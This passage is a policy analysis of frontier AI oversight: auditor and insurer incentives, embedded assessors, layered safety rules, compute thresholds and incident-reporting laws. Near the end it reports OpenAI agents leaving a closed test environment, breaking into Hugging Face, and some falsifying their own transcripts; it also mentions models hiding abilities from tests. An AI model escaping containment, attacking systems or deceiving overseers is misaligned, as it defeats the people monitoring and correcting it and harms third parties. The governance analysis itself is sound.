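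Once certified, a developer may also see no reason to do more than the standard requires. It would still face claims outside the safe harbour, which would give it some incentive to take precautions that reduce both misuse and accidents, such as monitoring how a model behaves. But those claims would do little to encourage precautions that only prevent misuse. Certifiers could raise their standards as the technology improved, but a certifier that did so could lose clients to less strict competitors.

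The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The trial covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the arrangements:

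- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new terms were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came more from their incentives than from their character. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

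This is direct evidence that better audits can make a separate rule more effective. The legal limits stayed the same, and plants came closer to complying because the regulator received more accurate information. The changes were introduced together, though, so the trial provides little evidence of how much each contributed. Engineers can also check a chimney audit by measuring the emissions again, whereas two competent teams might reasonably disagree about whether an AI model is deceptive.

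Random assignment is hard to reconcile with Ball's proposal, in which private bodies compete because developers choose their certifier. Repeat checks and pooled payment would fit it more easily. Brundage and colleagues suggest other safeguards, including standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

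### Insurance as private oversight

An insurer has reason to want accurate audits because it pays when something goes wrong. Insurance could therefore link liability, which creates costs, to private oversight, which could reduce them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Otherwise, it merely spreads the cost. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

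Insurers can reduce harm most where existing incentives are weakest. One case is the judgment-proof problem in Shavell's model, in which a company ignores harm beyond its own assets. For example, a developer might have $1 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident, which precautions costing $20 million would halve.

| | Saving from the precautions | Does the developer take them? |
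|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million | No |
| Full cover, premium based on a reliable audit | $50 million | Yes |
| Full cover, same premium whatever the developer does | $0 | No |
| Cover of $2 billion, premium based on a reliable audit | $15 million | No |

Without insurance, the developer counts only its own $1 billion in assets, so precautions that cut the risk by half a percentage point save it $5 million. Under full cover, the insurer expects to pay $100 million without the precautions and $50 million with them, so a premium that reflects the audit gives the developer a good reason to take them. If the premium is the same either way, insurance removes even the original small incentive. Under the smaller policy, the developer saves $10 million on the premium and $5 million on the risk to its own assets, which together are less than the precautions cost.

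Insurers can also set conditions for cover, monitor the client, require it to pay part of each loss, or fund safety research. Trout notes that insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and that some have encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm third parties. When a product injures its buyers, the maker already risks losing customers, so an insurer adds less.

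For frontier AI, Trout prefers a narrow insurance mandate covering catastrophes, which ordinary policies often exclude. The mandate would encourage a few major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. The members would pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a reason to insist on good audits. A single insurer would also have no competitors to undercut. The mandate would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout thinks a broad mandate with low coverage limits would work worse. He does not expect the specialised insurer to appear without government action, so its benefits remain a prediction drawn from theory and other industries.

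A safe harbour that shields certified developers from liability for misuse would also weaken oversight by insurers. If victims can't sue over misuse, the insurer has no misuse claims to pay and no reason to check the developer's precautions against it. A legislature that wanted both the safe harbour and the insurer's oversight could require certified developers to insure a fund for victims of misuse, which would give the insurer a financial reason to care how strict the audit was.

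### Who controls the embedded assessors

Two developers have recently brought outside assessors into their offices, which gives some evidence on how independent such assessments can be. Neither arrangement carries legal protection. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

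The terms differ considerably. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes METR's terms at Anthropic, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) describes Transluce's. Apollo's appear in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

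| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, with access similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in preset categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
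| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Nothing about internal-only models | Nothing from staff interviews unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

METR's first results at Anthropic show how much the power to redact matters. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason may well be sincere, and the redactions do not mean that the conclusions are wrong, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

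By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a trial earlier in the year covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted. Deeper access may bring heavier redaction, because assessors see more that a competitor would want. Two reports are too few to establish this, and the difference could also arise because the October subject, how far AI speeds up a company's own research, is unusually sensitive.

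Redaction also removes a check on the assessors. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that published evidence lets other scientists judge whether an assessor did good work, and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly assessors. The right to disclose redactions preserves a little of this check. METR, Transluce and Apollo can all say when missing material affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

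These terms still improve on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Critics compare the new programme with Sam Altman's more recent pledge of employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of it. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, which a six-week pilot cannot provide.

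An auditor's independence also depends on who pays it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in the same announcement, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI's 2025 terms promised that no payment would depend on an assessor's results. That rule is useful, but it leaves the developer free to hire a different assessor next time, which was one of the freedoms the Gujarat trial removed.

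Who receives the unredacted report also matters legally. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This could help a future plaintiff, because the directors could not then deny having been told of a problem. A licensing regulator or an insurer would also need the complete version, and could make it a condition of a licence or a policy. If a legislature instead attached a safe harbour to such assessments, control over scope, staff and redactions would become much more valuable to developers, so the legislature would first have to take most of that control away from them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

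## Safety rules on model developers and on the firms that adapt models

Auditors and embedded assessors study a model inside the company that trained it, but many people will use that model only through another company's product, such as a program that summarises doctors' notes. This second company adapts the general model to one field and does some safety work of its own. A safety rule for either company can therefore change how much work the other does.

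Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this relationship formally in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They compare no rule, a rule for the developer, a rule for the specialist and rules for both, which are the four cases needed to measure how the rules interact. In their model, a weak minimum standard for the specialist alone, meaning one below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway, can make the final product less safe than having no rule at all. Suitable minimums for both companies can make it safer and also leave both companies better off.

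The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version in July 2026. In *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, Yildirim (2026) gives third-party audits as an example of what a developer might cut back when only specialists have to meet a standard.

### How the two companies share the work

The developer moves first and brings the product to a safety level b₀, at a cost of c₀·b₀². The specialist then raises it to a final level b₁, at a cost of c₁·(b₁ − b₀)². The squares mean that each further step costs more than the last. In the simplest version, safety is all that customers pay for, so revenue is r·b₁. The developer gets a share δ of it. The payoffs are

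developer: δ·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

Before any of this, a regulator may announce a minimum for b₀, b₁ or both. A company that would lose money can decline to take part, and then neither company earns anything.

In a simplified example, the developer's share is one half, r = 2, and both costs are 1, so the developer earns b₁ − b₀² and the specialist earns b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)².

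Without rules, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens 0.5 above the level it receives from the developer. The developer can predict this, so it chooses its own safety level, b₀, to maximise b₀ + 0.5 − b₀². This gives b₀ = 0.5 and a final level of 1.0.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to reach at least 0.9, a level the product already exceeds. This requirement lowers final safety to 0.9, because the specialist must now reach that level even if the developer invests nothing. The developer can therefore stop investing and earn 0.9 instead of 0.75. The specialist is left with 0.09, which is still better than walking away.

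| Minimums | b₀ | b₁ | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.75 | 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.75 |
| Specialist 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0² = 0.90 | 0.9 − 0.9² = 0.09 |
| Specialist 0.9, developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.75 | 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.75 |
| Specialist 2.0, developer 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 − 1.0² = 1.00 | 2.0 − 1.0² = 1.00 |
| Specialist 2.0 | 0.586 | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.586² = 1.66 | 2.0 − 1.414² = 0.00 |

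A minimum investment of 0.5 for the developer would change nothing on its own, because the developer already invests that much. Combined with the specialist's minimum, it prevents a safety loss of 0.1. The interaction is therefore +0.1, although the two rules together only leave safety at the level it would have with neither rule.

With minimums of 1.0 and 2.0, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more. They could not have achieved this by agreement, because once the developer had invested 1.0, the specialist would do best to stop at 1.5, which would earn it 1.25 and leave the developer with only 0.50. The developer would expect this and so would not invest 1.0. The two minimums make the agreement enforceable, so Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device. They suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

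A strict minimum for the specialist alone also brings safety to 2.0 (last row). The developer then invests just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and takes all the profit. Adding the developer's minimum does not make the product safer in that case, but it divides the cost more evenly and leaves the specialist some margin if its costs turn out higher than expected.

### When a weak rule backfires

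In the worked case, a minimum safety level that applies to the specialist alone lowers the product's safety only if it is between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the developer earns more by not changing its behavior. Safety falls most, by about a quarter, when the minimum is just above 0.75.

The range depends on how the companies share revenue. It runs from 0.9 to 1.0 if the developer gets a fifth, and starts at about 0.61 if the developer gets four fifths. A specialist that depends on a powerful developer is therefore more exposed to the problem.

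Laufer and colleagues give an example in which one developer and three specialists choose how much to invest in performance and safety. A safety minimum of 1.2 for the specialists alone makes the product less safe in two of the three fields and lowers total safety across all three. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer prevents these declines and makes the least safe product safer. In the example in a revised version of the paper, the specialists' minimum makes the product less safe in all three fields.

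They also prove how general the effect is. When safety is the only thing the companies choose, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire as long as each company gets a share of the revenue. When they also choose performance, the proof requires each company's costs to satisfy

c_ps < min(√(c_pp·c_ss), c_pp·r_s/r_p, c_ss·r_p/r_s)

Here c_pp and c_ss measure the cost of performance and of safety, c_ps measures how much working on one raises the cost of the other, and r_p and r_s measure how much each adds to revenue. If all the other terms equal 1, c_ps must be below 1. The condition ensures that, without regulation, both companies would invest in safety as well as performance. If neither invested in safety, it would start at zero and could not fall.

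Backfiring can also occur when both companies face a minimum but the developer's is too low. It never occurs when only the developer faces one. It can still occur if the companies negotiate their revenue shares after hearing about the rule. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and shares and found backfiring under all three bargaining methods they tried.

### A rival model

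*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, using a model in which one developer sells access to several competing specialists. In this model, a minimum safety standard for either the developer or the specialists never reduces safety. A weak standard may have no effect, because the specialists raise the safety of whatever they receive to the level they prefer, and so do less as the developer does more, until they have nothing left to add.

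Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in the earlier model and to its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The timing of the bargaining alone may explain it. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the companies share revenue on terms fixed in advance, so the specialist bears the full cost of any work the developer leaves undone. In Tsoy's model, they agree on an access fee after the developer has invested, so a developer that leaves its customers with more to do can charge them less.

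To see the effect of this change in the worked case, suppose the specialist keeps the whole revenue of 2·b₁ and pays the developer a flat fee equal to half of the specialist's profit. Without rules, the developer invests 0.5, the specialist adds 1.0, and the developer earns 0.75. Now the regulator requires a final level of 1.4, below the existing 1.5. If the developer invested nothing, the specialist would spend 1.4² = 1.96 to earn revenue of 2.8. The developer would get half of the remaining 0.84, or 0.42, so it does better by continuing to invest.

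In practice, the original result depends on whether a developer that neglects safety has to accept a lower price. A specialist can probably insist on a lower price if it can switch to another developer's model. The original result is more plausible when the specialist has built its whole product around one model, because it then has much less bargaining power.

In both models, a weak rule for specialists does not raise safety, and a very strict rule can drive companies out of the market, which Tsoy notes could slow the adoption of AI. Neither result comes from data on actual companies.

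### Hazards that specialists cannot repair

In both models, the developer's safety work and the specialist's add to the same total. This is reasonable for some hazards, such as a medical program that invents dosages, because the specialist can test the program on real notes and have doctors check its output. It is much less reasonable for hazards built into the base model, such as a tendency to deceive evaluators or detailed knowledge of how to carry out cyberattacks. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer points out that a company adapting a model cannot easily find the vulnerabilities it inherits.

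The backfiring effect persists even when repairs are expensive. Suppose safety costs the specialist a hundred times as much as in the worked case. Without rules, the final safety level is 0.505, nearly all of it from the developer. A minimum of 0.4 for the specialist leads the developer to cut its investment from 0.5 to about 0.34, and the specialist spends its entire revenue closing the gap to 0.4.

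The outcome is better if the specialist cannot repair the product at all. A specialist that must deliver 0.6 and can add nothing will only buy a model that already reaches 0.6. The developer would rather supply one and earn 0.6 − 0.6² = 0.24 than lose the sale. In principle, then, a rule for specialists can pressure developers to fix the hazards that only developers can fix.

That pressure depends on someone detecting the hazard. If the specialist and the regulator both miss it, the product passes and the developer has no reason to remove the hazard. The backfiring effect could then be worse than calculated, because a developer's general safety work may reduce hidden hazards as well as visible ones. When the developer in the worked case cuts its investment from 0.5 to 0, the specialist can make up only for the lost work on visible hazards. A regulator would measure the product's safety as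 0.9, but its actual safety would be lower.

Laufer and colleagues also assume that the regulator enforces its minimums strictly, but the backfiring effect persists even when enforcement is quite weak. Suppose the specialist faces an expected penalty of just 0.04 for ignoring the 0.9 minimum. The developer now has to invest 0.2 to keep the specialist willing to comply, but it still earns 0.86 instead of 0.75, and final safety is still 0.9. Poor measurement is a more serious problem than occasional lapses in enforcement, especially for hazards in the base model, because a regulator can penalise only the shortfalls it detects.

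The developer in this model also pays nothing when the product causes harm. If it were liable for the finished product, it would have more reason to care about that product's safety, much as it would with a larger share of revenue, but it could still leave the safety work to the specialist.

Laufer and colleagues' model also assumes that a specialist can't make a product less safe, since b₁ can never be lower than b₀. They acknowledge that this can happen when a company trains an AI model further to improve its performance, especially if anyone can download the model. A rule that applied only to developers wouldn't cover this, so specialists need some duties even when the base model is safe.

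### The two layers of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both model developers and the firms that adapt their models. Companies that build high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must manage risks, provide for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, with some exceptions for open-source models. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, which it does mainly on the basis of training compute, the developer must also evaluate the model and reduce serious risks.

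When a company builds a hiring tool on one of these most advanced models, both the company and the model's developer must therefore meet safety requirements. If the company uses a smaller model instead, it must still meet safety requirements, but the developer mainly has to provide information. This second arrangement can backfire if the safety requirements are weak. The developer's duty to provide information partly offsets this problem by helping the company find inherited flaws and choose a better model. Smaller models are also less likely to have the most dangerous capabilities.

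The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect before those for high-risk systems, and according to this theory, a rule for developers alone cannot backfire. Because the high-risk duties start later, researchers could test the theory by checking whether developers of smaller models reduce their safety testing once their customers have to meet the new requirements, and comparing them with developers that have safety duties of their own. Nobody yet knows whether the Act's requirements are weak in the theory's sense, because that depends on what companies would have done without the Act. Laufer says the theoretical model does not measure any existing law.

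### Regulating only uses

Some people would regulate only how companies and individuals use AI. In one version of the argument, which AI-Radar summarises, licences and restrictions on models burden law-abiding companies while others get around them, because anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost. On this view, regulators should instead set duties according to the risk of each use. This approach also puts responsibility on the companies that know most about the setting, since a developer cannot anticipate every way a hospital might use its model.

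The argument about copying is strong for models that anyone can already download, but weaker for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company can still change or withdraw it. The argument is also a reason for regulators to act before release, while there is still only one copy to control.

Use-based rules leave a larger gap when no specialist or customer is involved, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's incidents happened during research, development and testing, before any outside company had access to the models. A rule for hospitals or banks could not have prevented them. The EU's rules for models do cover this stage. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI reported the July attack to the European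 AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models.

Britain has so far relied on what its government calls a context-based approach, in which duties depend on where and how people use AI. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants Britain to add rules for the most powerful models and compares these models to aircraft. If engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing, a government would regulate its design as well as how airlines flew it. The comparison works well for hazards built into a model but less well for harms from particular uses, because engineers know what a plane is for, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses its developer did not plan.

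*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI rather than particular models or their uses. It compares this with the regulation of financial firms, whose products also change quickly. Such rules could cover internal testing and security, which affect every model a company builds. The paper does not propose this as the only form of AI regulation, so these rules could operate alongside duties for firms that adapt models.

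The Center for Data Innovation recommends separate laws for frontier models and for harms from deployed systems, with references between them where appropriate. These references could keep the laws consistent and also encourage developers to do safety work. For instance, a medical regulator could accept a product only if the developer of its base model had passed an independent evaluation. A developer that left safety work to the specialists who adapt its model would then lose customers.

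## Backup rules that share one compute threshold

When developers and the firms that adapt their models both have safety duties, two rules will sometimes cover the same hazard. Several states may also regulate one developer in nearly the same way. This redundancy is useful only if whatever disables one rule would leave another working.

### When a second safeguard helps

The American political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in public administration in 1969, when reformers usually treated duplication as waste. He took the argument from engineering, where a system with spare parts can be more reliable than any single part. A car with two separate braking circuits can still stop if one of them leaks. Landau found the same principle in the US constitution, where two legislative chambers, a president and the courts can catch one another's mistakes. He recognised that the argument holds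 only if the spare does not fail for the same reason as the original.

Three checks that each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, if their misses are independent. But the three may all depend on one trigger, such as a legal definition, that has to be met before any of them applies. If the trigger fails in a share *c* of dangerous cases, and each of *n* checks misses a share *m* of the rest, the total share missed is

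c + (1 − c)·mⁿ

With c = 0.05, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent, which is 51 times the previous miss rate. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing.

| Arrangement | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1% |
| Three checks with a shared trigger that fails 5% of the time | 5.1% |
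| The same, plus a fourth check with the same trigger | 5.0% |
| The same three, with a trigger that fails 2.5% of the time | 2.6% |
| The same three (5% trigger), plus an independent check that misses half of all cases | 2.5% |

A fourth good check adds almost nothing if it has the same trigger. A poor one that works independently halves the misses.

In 2004, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied to the case for redundancy with three reasons why posting more guards at nuclear sites might not make them safer. One is that the extra safeguard can itself cause a common failure, since every new guard is another insider who might help a thief.

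Another is shirking, in which each guard does less because others are on duty. If three checkers each relax and miss 30 percent instead of 10, together they miss 2.7 percent, which is 27 times the planned 0.1 percent but still less than the 10 percent that one careful checker would miss. Officials in three states who receive the same incident report could easily do this, each assuming that another is investigating.

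Sagan's last reason is that people who feel protected take greater risks. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather in 1986 partly because managers trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed, but the cold had stiffened both. In an AI company, managers who believe that three checks together miss only 0.1 percent of dangerous tests might approve 1,000 such tests, where they would have approved 100 with one check. They would expect one failure, but with the shared trigger in the table they would get about 51. With 100 tests and a single check on the same trigger, they would get about 15.

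These are arguments against counting safeguards without asking how they fail. Landau's case still holds for safeguards that are independent. Sagan's evidence comes from case histories, so it shows that these effects happen but not how often, and nobody has measured them for AI laws.

### One number behind several duties

Many duties in California's SB 53 depend on one definition, that of a frontier model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A company that has trained one must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. If it also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework and regularly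 send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its frontier models internally. Reporting incidents with models below the compute threshold is "encouraged, but not required". Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only when a developer meets both the compute and revenue conditions.

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. The three laws therefore provide much less backup than one would expect from three laws. They would help if one state failed to enforce its law, but an event outside California's definition is also outside the other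 two.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, so the European rule is a little less rigid.

A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a piece of text, often a word or part of one). A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about

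6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is well above the European threshold and about a third of the way to the Californian one. For models in this range, EU law backs up the American laws. But both thresholds are based on training compute, so a dangerous model trained with little compute can fall below both.

### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

Legislators chose training compute because, for years, models trained with more of it were more capable in fairly predictable ways. Better algorithms weaken this link by achieving the same capability with less compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 model in mathematics and programming. R1 builds on an earlier DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule above, training the earlier model took about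 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The further training that produced R1 added comparatively little.

If the computation needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, then a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h) after *t* months. A tenfold drop, to 10²⁵, takes about 3.3 halvings. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a historical halving time of 16 months, at which the drop would take about four and a half years. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was closer to eight months, at which it would take a little over two years. Both figures come from older models and may not describe the current pace, but at either rate a fixed threshold would be outdated within a few years.

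Developers also now get more capability from computation after the main training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less total computation than the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5, because it focused more on the later stages of training. California's count includes those stages but leaves out the computation that a finished model uses when it runs, so a thousand agents built on one model count the same as a single agent. The definition also does not explicitly cover the computation used to run a large model to produce training material for a smaller one, so a developer might not count it.

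The threshold is also becoming too broad. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Some of these will be old or inefficient models that pose no unusual danger. The law would then cover hundreds of models and could still miss a dangerous one, a drift the Reason Foundation warns about.

### A first filter, and what could back it up

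Compute is easy to measure, and it is still useful for deciding which models to examine. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold also spares universities and small companies from rules meant for the largest firms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that governments should use training compute as an initial filter for closer scrutiny, but not as the only basis for deciding what safety measures a model needs. That distinction still holds up, because a filter that identifies most of the dangerous models with little effort is valuable as long as something else can identify the rest.

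The alternatives have gaps of their own, in different places.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP in SB 53 | An efficient model, or one that uses heavy computation after training |
| Revenue | $500 million in SB 53 | A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing |
| Spending on compute | $100 million in an early version of the RAISE Act | A firm that builds cheaply on another firm's model |
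| Tested capability | A model's score on a test of hacking skill | A model that its developer tested badly, or that hid its ability |
| Status of the developer | Duties covering all of a frontier developer's models | A newcomer that has not yet qualified as a frontier developer |

(The spending figure is from Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, which describes the New York bill before its enactment.)

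A capability test comes closest to measuring what legislators care about, but someone has to run it first. If duties apply only to models that do well on the test, developers have a reason to test carelessly. LawAI finds a similar problem in SB 53's summaries of internal risks. The law requires large developers to submit whatever assessments they make but sets no minimum, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly.

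A law's coverage depends on how it combines its triggers as well as on which ones it uses. If each of two triggers misses 5 percent of dangerous cases, and their errors are unrelated, a law that requires both will miss 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. A law that applies when either is met will miss 0.05², or 0.25 percent. SB 53 requires both for its heavier duties, with good reason, because an either-or rule covers many more harmless companies. But for a duty as light as sending a short incident report, covering too many companies does little harm, so the either-or rule looks better.

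### What the Hugging Face attack tested

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had left their closed test environment without being told to. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and others on a more capable model that it had not released. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced it.

On paper, at least four laws required developers to report serious incidents. The table compares their definitions.

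| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Death or serious harm to health | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control |
| Large-scale damage | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment | Catastrophic harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
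| Other grounds | Breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights | A model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

#### Europe

OpenAI reported the attack to the European AI Office, but LawAI's analysis suggests that a narrower reading of the Act would not have required a report. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. That leaves serious harm to property as a ground for reporting, but "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects. The definition of a reportable incident fits badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

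The Commission has tried to close the gap through interpretation. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and a code of practice that OpenAI signed does the same. Neither document binds a court. LawAI argues that these breaches include attacks by a model, though the wording might seem to cover only attacks on one. It points out that the guidelines include cases where a model copies itself out of a secure environment.

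It was also unclear whether the Act applied, because its duties cover models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that was mainly responsible. CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points to the exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. Sol, however, reached the public on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI considers Sol the more natural basis for the report, since the Act covers incidents to which a model contributed indirectly. Once Sol brought the incident within the Act, the report also had to cover the internal model.

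The duty to report therefore depended on several disputed readings all being accepted. If three such readings each had an independent 80 percent chance of surviving in court, all three would survive about half the time. In practice the chances are probably linked, because a judge who interprets the Act by its purpose would tend to accept all of them. LawAI makes a good case for that approach, since a duty meant to keep regulators informed is of little use if it excludes the events they most need to know about. But the outcome in July depended partly on OpenAI accepting a broad reading, and on when it happened to release a product.

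#### California

Under SB 53, the attack could have qualified only as deception, because the other three categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Arnold and Llerena divide this category into three tests:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This must have happened outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour.
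- It must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

They thought the second test was arguably met, since OpenAI was measuring hacking ability and had not planned an attack on a real company. The first was uncertain in July because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. LawAI's later account reports that some agents falsified their own transcripts, which makes deception much easier to argue. The third test remains the hardest to meet. The damage was limited, and an increase in hacking ability does not obviously show that 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage has become more likely. The test also requires officials to judge the risk before the developer has to send them the information they would need to do so.

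Even a clear case of deception would count only if it involved a frontier model. LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether OpenAI trained the internal model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sol's involvement might have been enough by itself, if Sol is above that threshold. Because all three states share the threshold, the most capable model in the incident may have been outside the definition in every one of them, regardless of what it did.

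If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days after discovering the incident to report when it happened, why it qualified, and whether it involved internal use, along with a "short and plain" description. This report would have added little to what the company published anyway.

#### A different kind of backup

The laws also shared the weakness that a developer can report only what it has noticed. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. If Hugging Face had missed the breach or kept quiet, every duty they placed on OpenAI would have failed together.

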